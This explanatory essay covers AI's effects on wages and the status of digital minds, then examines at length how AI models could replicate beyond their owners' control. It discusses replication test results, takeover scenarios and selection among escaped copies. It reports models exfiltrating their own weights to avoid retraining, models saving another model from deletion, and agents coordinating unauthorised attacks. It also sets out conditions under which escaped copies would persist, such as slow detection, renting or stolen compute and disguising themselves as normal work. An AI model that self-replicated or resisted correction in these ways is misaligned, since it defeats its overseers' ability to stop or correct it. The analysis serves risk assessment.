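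But workers who left the automated economy would need land and tools. *parrotrobot's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a model in which wages fall to zero because investors move all their capital into an automated industry where it earns more. Workers in that model would be better off if they could close their own economy to the automated one. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* warns that scarce resources that nobody can reproduce may worsen a decline in wages.

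If landowners receive a tenth of all income, each thousandfold increase in computing power halves the value of a unit of computing power. In the plumber example, that value would fall from $10 to $5, and plumbers would earn $20 instead of $40. Companies would stop adding computing power when a unit was worth no more than it cost to supply, and wages would then be at Hanson's level.

Wages also depend on whether software or computing power comes first. Suppose AI could do only bookkeeping until there were 95 units of computing power per pair. By then, plumbers would earn $196 an hour and bookkeepers $2. When software for plumbing arrived, plumbers' pay would drop to $40, and bookkeepers' pay would rise to $10 because much of the computing power would move to plumbing. Restrepo expects sudden changes like these if software arrives late and computing power is plentiful, but gradual changes if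 computing power is the scarcer of the two.

### Is AI a perfect substitute?

Albrecht objects that the comparison with horses assumes what it needs to prove, that AI is a perfect substitute for people. If it is, any cost advantage is enough for employers to use only AI. But so far AI has replaced people mainly in particular tasks, and jobs contain many tasks.

People would lose their work as horses did, he argues, only if none of the money anyone spends paid for human work at any stage of production. Making a cup of coffee takes a barista, a roaster, a farmer and someone to build the lorry. If AI makes the coffee cheaper, customers spend what they save on something else, which may need more human work. As goods became cheaper in the twentieth century, Americans spent more of their money on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. The industries that buy the most software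 pay more of their income to workers (67%) than those that buy the least (55%).

Albrecht then tries an extreme case. Suppose 85% of spending goes to things that need no human work, and the other 15% goes to things like surgery and live performance. If workers are paid 30% of that 15%, they still receive 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. If they receive 60% now, their total pay would stay the same if the economy grew about thirteenfold.

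Trammell doubts that people will keep spending so much on human work, because he expects AI to keep inventing alternatives. Albrecht reports that Trammell compares human services with original Coca-Cola, which had half the soda market before Diet Coke, energy drinks and many other products reduced its share to less than a fifth. Albrecht replies that this would have to happen to every human service at once. He also cites experiments in which people valued a human-made artwork 44% more if others could not have it, and an AI-made one 21% more.

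Albrecht is right that demand for human work is unlikely to reach zero. Workers in Restrepo's model also keep their jobs, but a job can pay too little to live on. The evidence from software and services comes from machines that could replace only some of what people do, and similar evidence in 1910 would have wrongly suggested that demand for horses would last.

Even an imperfect substitute can hold wages down. If an AI system does $100 worth of work in an hour, and a person working with it raises this to $104, nobody will pay the person more than $4 an hour. Albrecht accepts that a person has to add enough to justify the wage, but he expects people to add much more in work such as surgery or aviation, where mistakes are very serious and the law may also require a person.

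### Votes and incomes when minds can be copied

If most income goes to the owners of computing power, a government could tax them and pay everyone a guaranteed income. In the last row of the table, the owners receive $950 an hour for each pair of workers, so a tax of just over 5% would double the workers' incomes.

Such a payment is affordable only if the number of people who qualify grows slowly. Shulman and Bostrom consider what would happen if some AI systems had interests that mattered morally as much as a person's. They call such systems digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) acknowledge in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that it is uncertain whether any present AI system is a digital mind.

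Suppose a country shares $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, so that each receives $10,000. Then a million digital minds become eligible, and their number doubles every month. After ten months there are about a billion of them, and the payment has fallen below $900. That is too little for a person to live on, though it might be enough for a digital mind. Paying according to need would not help people either, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

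Voting has the same problem. Giving each person one vote works partly because nobody can manufacture voters. If a party could make a million minds that reliably supported it, elections would depend on who could afford the most copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to change the rule or regulate the creation of such minds.

Limits on digital minds could be unjust if people would never accept the same limits on themselves. Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if they could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Society would probably require parents to show that they could support their children, or limit the number of births. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. Rules that people would accept for themselves in these circumstances may also be fair to digital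 minds.

Labour law assumes that workers cannot be copied. If one person in a million is willing to work for $1 an hour, employers can fill only a few jobs at that wage, but if one digital mind is willing and companies may copy it, they can fill every job it can do. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, so its consent would not be enough to protect it. Governments might have to enforce minimum wages for digital minds running on privately owned computers.

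## Copies outside their owner's control

Rules about wages and votes work only if somebody knows how many copies exist and can stop them. This is fairly easy with cars. The fault that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses affected 3,067 vehicles, and that number could grow only if Waymo put more cars with the same software on the road. Private owners sometimes ignore recall letters, but the number of dangerous cars still cannot exceed the number the factory built. The number of copies of an AI model has no such limit, because people other than its developer may be able to copy it, and the model may be able to copy itself.

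### Who makes the copy

| Who makes the copy | Example | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | A developer runs its model for paying customers | The owner, or a government that can give the owner orders |
| A user of downloadable weights | A company runs a published model on its own server | The user, or an authority that finds the server |
| A thief | A criminal group runs weights stolen from a developer | The police or the hosting company, once they find the server |
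| The model | An agent starts copies on servers that nobody assigned to it | Anyone who finds the copies faster than they replace themselves |

A developer can thoroughly withdraw the copies it runs itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Anthropic withdrew both models, and an October analysis in Lawfare dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. A car maker could not take back every car of two models and return them all within three weeks, but Anthropic's customers had used the models over the internet and had never held the weights, so nobody had to track down any copies.

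The same order would have achieved much less against a model with downloadable weights. The developer could delete the file from its website, but the copies already on other people's disks would still work. A corrected version would help only if the people running the old one chose to install it.

Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, although fewer people have them. Thieves need somewhere to run the model, and the strongest models need a lot of expensive hardware.

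Only a model that copied itself could become more numerous without anyone deciding that it should.

### One successor per copy

Suppose that each unauthorised copy sets up r successors, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If N₀ copies escape, the expected number after t generations is

$$N_t = N_0 \, r^t$$

The threshold is at r = 1, as it was for the cold spreading through a school. At r = 0.9, a hundred escaped copies leave about 12 in the twentieth generation. At r = 1.1, the same hundred become about 670 after twenty generations. The number doubles in

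$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.1} \approx 7.3 \text{ generations}$$

which is about a week if a generation lasts a day, and more than two months if it lasts ten days. The growth continues until the copies run short of computers.

These are averages, and a single copy's descendants can easily die out by chance. If the number of successors varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, this happens about 82% of the time when r = 1.1. With a hundred copies at the start, the descendants almost never all die out.

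Getting r below 1 is not enough to make the problem go away. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, points out that new copies may keep escaping while the old ones die out. If F copies escape in each generation, the unauthorised population U changes by the rule

$$U_{t+1} = rU_t + F$$

and settles at F/(1 − r). With ten escapes per generation and r = 0.9, there are always about a hundred copies at large, even though every family of copies eventually dies out. If the company that owns the model also runs 10% more agents in each generation, and the same share of them escape, the unauthorised population grows by 10% per generation too. In that case it settles at about five times the number of new escapes. A regulator who checked only whether escaped copies could sustain themselves would miss this completely.

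### When copies help each other

The value of r may also depend on how many copies there are. Cadotte simulated two families of agents that each started with 256 members. Alone, each family shrank to about 3% of its original size within twelve generations. When agents from one family could help those of the other reproduce, both families grew in all 32 runs, by about twentyfold on average.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out what cooperation does to the threshold. In their model, agents try to add more agents to the population. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of agents is lost during the time an attempt takes. If agents act alone, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the population grows only when

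$$q > \frac{\mu}{\kappa}$$

This is equivalent to r > 1, because an agent survives for 1/μ attempts on average and so leaves κq/μ successors. If a success adds one agent per existing agent and a fifth of the agents are lost in each attempt, attempts have to succeed more than 20% of the time, whatever the size of the population.

If the agents work together on one attempt, a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success for N agents is

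$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where p₀ is the chance measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β describes how much they gain from cooperating. Now there is a critical size. In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% chance of success, safely below the 20% needed for growth. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the group adds only about two percentage points at first. But a group of more than about 463 would pass 20% and start to grow, although no individual agent had become more capable.

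Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy, and the figure of 463 is not an estimate for any real system. The critical size is extremely sensitive to β, falling to about 86 if β doubles and rising to about 13,400 if β halves. The model also assumes that large and small groups lose agents at the same rate, although a large group may be easier to notice. The practical worry remains, because OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on mathematics but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16.

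### Early tests of replication

This matters only if a model can make a working copy of itself. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two models with downloadable weights had done so, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. In a later test by the same group, a smaller model succeeded in 70% of trials. The models already had access to the computer where the copy would run, so the tests measured whether they could install and start a model, which is a fairly ordinary task for a programmer.

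In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which tests the separate steps an agent would need to copy itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tried five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts will pass such a task more than half the time. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, though they were improving quickly.

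The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats the Fudan and RepliBench results as conflicting and calls the evidence speculative. The results conflict less than the review suggests, because Fudan tested a short, easy version of the whole task and RepliBench tested harder parts of it one by one. The review is right that neither showed an agent getting past a realistic series of obstacles and then continuing without help.

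### Replication tests in 2026

The most informative test so far came from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one instruction and no further help. The agent had to break into a server, install a complete working model there and check that the new copy answered questions. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. Some models often refused, so the results depend on whether refusals count.

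| Model that did the work | Success when it tried | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a copy of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. This matters for r because a chain that Opus 4.6 began would continue with Qwen3.5, which is much worse at the task. Only the Qwen models made copies that inherited their abilities.

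Those copies could continue the process. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. Such chains are less reliable than a single step. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first server, 9% on a second and 6% on a third.

A third of Qwen3.6-27B's attempts succeed, so if every server were as easy as the first, each copy would have to make more than three attempts for r to exceed 1. At a 6% success rate, each would have to make about 17. Time would not be the main obstacle, since an attempt takes less than about an hour.

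Air and colleagues expect that an agent's biggest difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have the right chips and that it could break into. In the laboratory, the researchers built the servers themselves, gave each a single weakness of a common type and left out the defences that a company would normally have. They also told the agent which server to attack and made sure that the server had the right chips, which few servers on the internet have.

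Anthropic has looked at a way round this shortage, using small models on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and other models at least as strong could complete the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

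They think the number of copies might double only every few days. That is slow for a computer virus, but it would still leave people little time to respond. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in two months if there were enough vulnerable devices. Owners seldom check what software an oven is running, and no one could switch off all the copies from one place.

### What would set r outside the laboratory

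The number of successors depends on how often a copy can start another and how long it survives:

$$r = s \times T$$

where s is the number of successors per day and T is the number of days before someone shuts the copy down. According to a 2024 security report that Air and colleagues cite, the typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. If a copy finds one usable server every five days and lasts for ten, then r is 2. Cutting the time to detection from ten days to four would bring r down to 0.8, without any change to the model. But moving a large model between servers and running it there is also normal business for many companies, so it may not look suspicious.

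A copy could also rent its computers honestly. Renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. To keep r at 1 or more, the copy has to earn enough to pay its rent for as long as it runs and to set up a successor.

A copy that rents computers would have to earn the rent in competition with legitimate companies. They can use the newest chips, each of which serves far more agents, and can offer better models than the copy could run. Customers would have little reason to buy from an anonymous seller with an older model unless it offered something that legitimate companies refuse to sell. Legitimate companies would also bid for the same chips. A copy on stolen computers avoids the rent, but the computers' owners have a reason to remove it.

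### Servers that buy their successors

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, September 2026) shows how self-copying software might pay for itself. It describes servers that share freely licensed videos, hold their own Bitcoin and pay their own rent. The servers follow fixed rules and contain no AI model. Every twelve hours, each server checks how much money it has. If its rent is paid for less than thirty days ahead, it pays for more. It buys another server if it would still have about ninety days' rent left, then installs its own software there and passes on 40% of its remaining money. A server about to run out of money sends what it has left to the richest of the others.

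Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software in a simulation. In one experiment, the first server had €10,000 and no income. There were 33 servers after 25 days. No more were created after that, and the last one expired on day 153. At €3.27 a day, the money was enough for about 3,060 days of server time, and replication divided that time among more servers without adding to it.

In the other experiment, the servers received an income. Over 510 days, there were 268 births and 190 deaths, and for most of that time between 40 and 80 servers were running. The experimenters limited the population by stopping the income when there were 60 servers, because their workstation could not handle many more, and restarting it when the number fell to 40. They had also set the income at ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments got lost in the simulated Bitcoin network. The experiment shows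 that the software can keep replacing its servers if the money comes in, but not whether anybody would pay. Storage on these servers costs about €241 per terabyte a month, roughly ten times as much as from an ordinary commercial provider, so only people whose material nobody else would host have a reason to buy it.

The servers also depend on people in ways that their rules do not show. They can buy new machines from only one company, which could raise its prices or close. Every minute, each server checks a single online repository for a new version of its software and installs any it finds. Whoever controls that repository can change or stop all the servers. An AI system that copied itself would be easier to contain if it had a similar weak point.

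### Whether models try

A model that can copy itself may never do so. Success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but Air and colleagues report that the institute observed no spontaneous attempts. Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers set up a situation that encouraged it. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus had learned from its training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes research in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion.

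These situations were staged, and the models may have behaved as they did partly because the researchers made copying such an obvious option. There is also some evidence from real companies. Early in 2026, the evaluation group METR examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change considerably within months. Any company could have left the study at any time without a public announcement, so the report covers only firms that were willing to have its conclusions published.

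### Developers' policies and governments

Developers gave replication less weight in their safety policies while models were getting better at it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that require stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it only a "checkpoint", which does not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities that can hold up a release to a category for research. Air and colleagues, who describe these changes, measured a rise in replication success from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart.

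One argument for the change is that copying is harmful mainly in combination with something else, such as hacking or fraud, and a developer can limit those directly. But this works only if somebody can still stop the copies once they start to do harm, which becomes harder if the copies can replace themselves.

Governments have mostly studied self-replication or named it as a danger. Britain tests AI models for the ability. A recital explaining the purpose of the European Union's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves among the risks of general-purpose AI. International statements on AI safety often include self-replication in a short list of red lines.

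*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that every copy an agent makes be entered in a register, and that the software connecting the agent to the outside world block anything from an unregistered copy. Registered agents would have to report any unregistered ones they encountered, and the law could make a company liable for what its agents' unregistered copies did. This could work well for a company that wants to obey the law. It would do little about a copy on a stolen server, because that copy need not use the approved software.

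*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists limits that a company can set by itself on the agents it uses: how many run, how much computing power they use and how much they may spend in total. These limits reduce the number of escapes, F in the equation above. Once copies are running elsewhere, the company has no more control over them than anyone else, and r depends on how quickly other people find them.

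### Could AI systems win by numbers?

In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers a much larger danger than a few hundred stray copies. He asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities worked together to overthrow humanity, and deliberately leaves aside why they might. He estimates several hundred million copies, which is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and about 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money, buy more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on it.

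Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems would find somewhere safe from people trying to switch off their servers. They could use payment or deception to get people to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. A safe place makes T in the threshold very long, so even copies that rarely reproduce could increase in number. But in his scenario, companies create most of the copies because they are profitable, and only a minority are escapees. The companies also give the copies they create control of robots, weapons and important decisions.

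No developer has the chips to run that many copies of today's best models, but a smaller number could still be dangerous. The assumption that the copies would cooperate matters more than their number. Copies of one model share the same weights but can have different instructions and information. Rival companies already use copies of the same model, and two copies may negotiate against each other on behalf of their users.

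A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret, but less so if its members are copies of the same model. If 100,000 copies knew of a plan and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. But the copies are not independent. If the weights make one copy willing to keep the secret, they probably make most of the others willing too, just as cars with the same software may all misread the same sign. Adding a copy therefore changes the risk of exposure less than adding another person who might object, because the main uncertainty is about the model that all the copies share.

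Some cooperation of this kind has already happened. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board inside the company's systems, exchanged discoveries there and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. The agents were pursuing rewards for a task, not planning to overthrow anyone. Other studies have found groups of agents that failed to cooperate or sabotaged one another. Copies can therefore cooperate but don't always do so, and Karnofsky's argument is best read as conditional. If very many capable copies shared a goal that conflicted with people's interests, their numbers would make them hard to defeat.

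He also says that AI systems with different owners might keep each other in check, but only if they don't all side with each other against people. He adds that a world with few AI systems could be more dangerous in one respect, because a system that began to copy itself would have little competition for servers.

Until AI systems were self-sufficient, even a victory would leave them needing enough people willing to work for them.

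### Natural selection among copies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems could become dangerous even if nobody designed them to be and they never coordinated. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how many descendants each variant leaves. If AI systems have all three, the variants that spread best will become common, whether or not they are good for people.

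Copies with the same weights and instructions can multiply forever without evolving, because they don't vary. But agents may also pass on notes and instructions, which each copy can revise, and people make thousands of altered versions of downloadable models.

Cadotte gives an example of how selection could invalidate a safety test. Suppose 90% of a company's agents have a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy at each opportunity, and the other 10% have a 51% chance, for an average of 6%. If the mix stays the same, the company can expect 4.8 unauthorised copies over eight generations with ten opportunities each. If the riskier agents leave twice as many successors as the others, they make up 93% of the population by the eighth generation, and the company can expect about 22 copies. Neither type's behaviour has changed, so testing each type again would give the same result.

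The simulated video servers provide a little evidence of selection. Each server inherited a level of caution, which determined how much money it kept in reserve and changed slightly at random from parent to successor. While there was income, the less cautious half started new servers about 50% faster. The more cautious half was supposed to survive better when income stopped, but died slightly faster. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. The population's make-up does not clearly confirm this, because on day 450 the most cautious group made up 43% of the servers and the least cautious 40%. The evidence also comes from a single run with generous income and short interruptions.

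The main reply to Hendrycks is that developers do the selecting. A company decides which models to release and which to delete, as a farmer decides which cows to breed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and builds on earlier versions, the developers' scoring rule influences which versions become parents. While developers have this kind of control, a variant that spreads itself without permission leaves only as many descendants as they allow.

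This is a good reply for copies that the owner controls, but breeders sometimes also get traits they do not want. Dog breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers choose models by test scores and sales, and competition may push them to accept a model that is worse in ways they do not measure. Hendrycks's argument can apply even when people do the selecting, provided their choices favour traits that are bad for people in general.

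The reply does not apply to escaped copies, because the developer no longer chooses among them. The people who hunt for them remove the copies that are easiest to find, so the ones that remain are harder to find on average. Similarly, the bacteria that survive an antibiotic tend to be the ones that are harder to kill.

How far escaped copies could evolve depends on r, the average number of new copies each one makes. At r = 0.9, one escaped copy leads to a total of ten on average, including itself, which leaves very little variation for selection to act on. If one copy in a thousand were a variant with r above 1, each escape would have at most a 1% chance of producing one. A hundred escapes would produce one on average, and its descendants might keep multiplying after all the other copies had died out.
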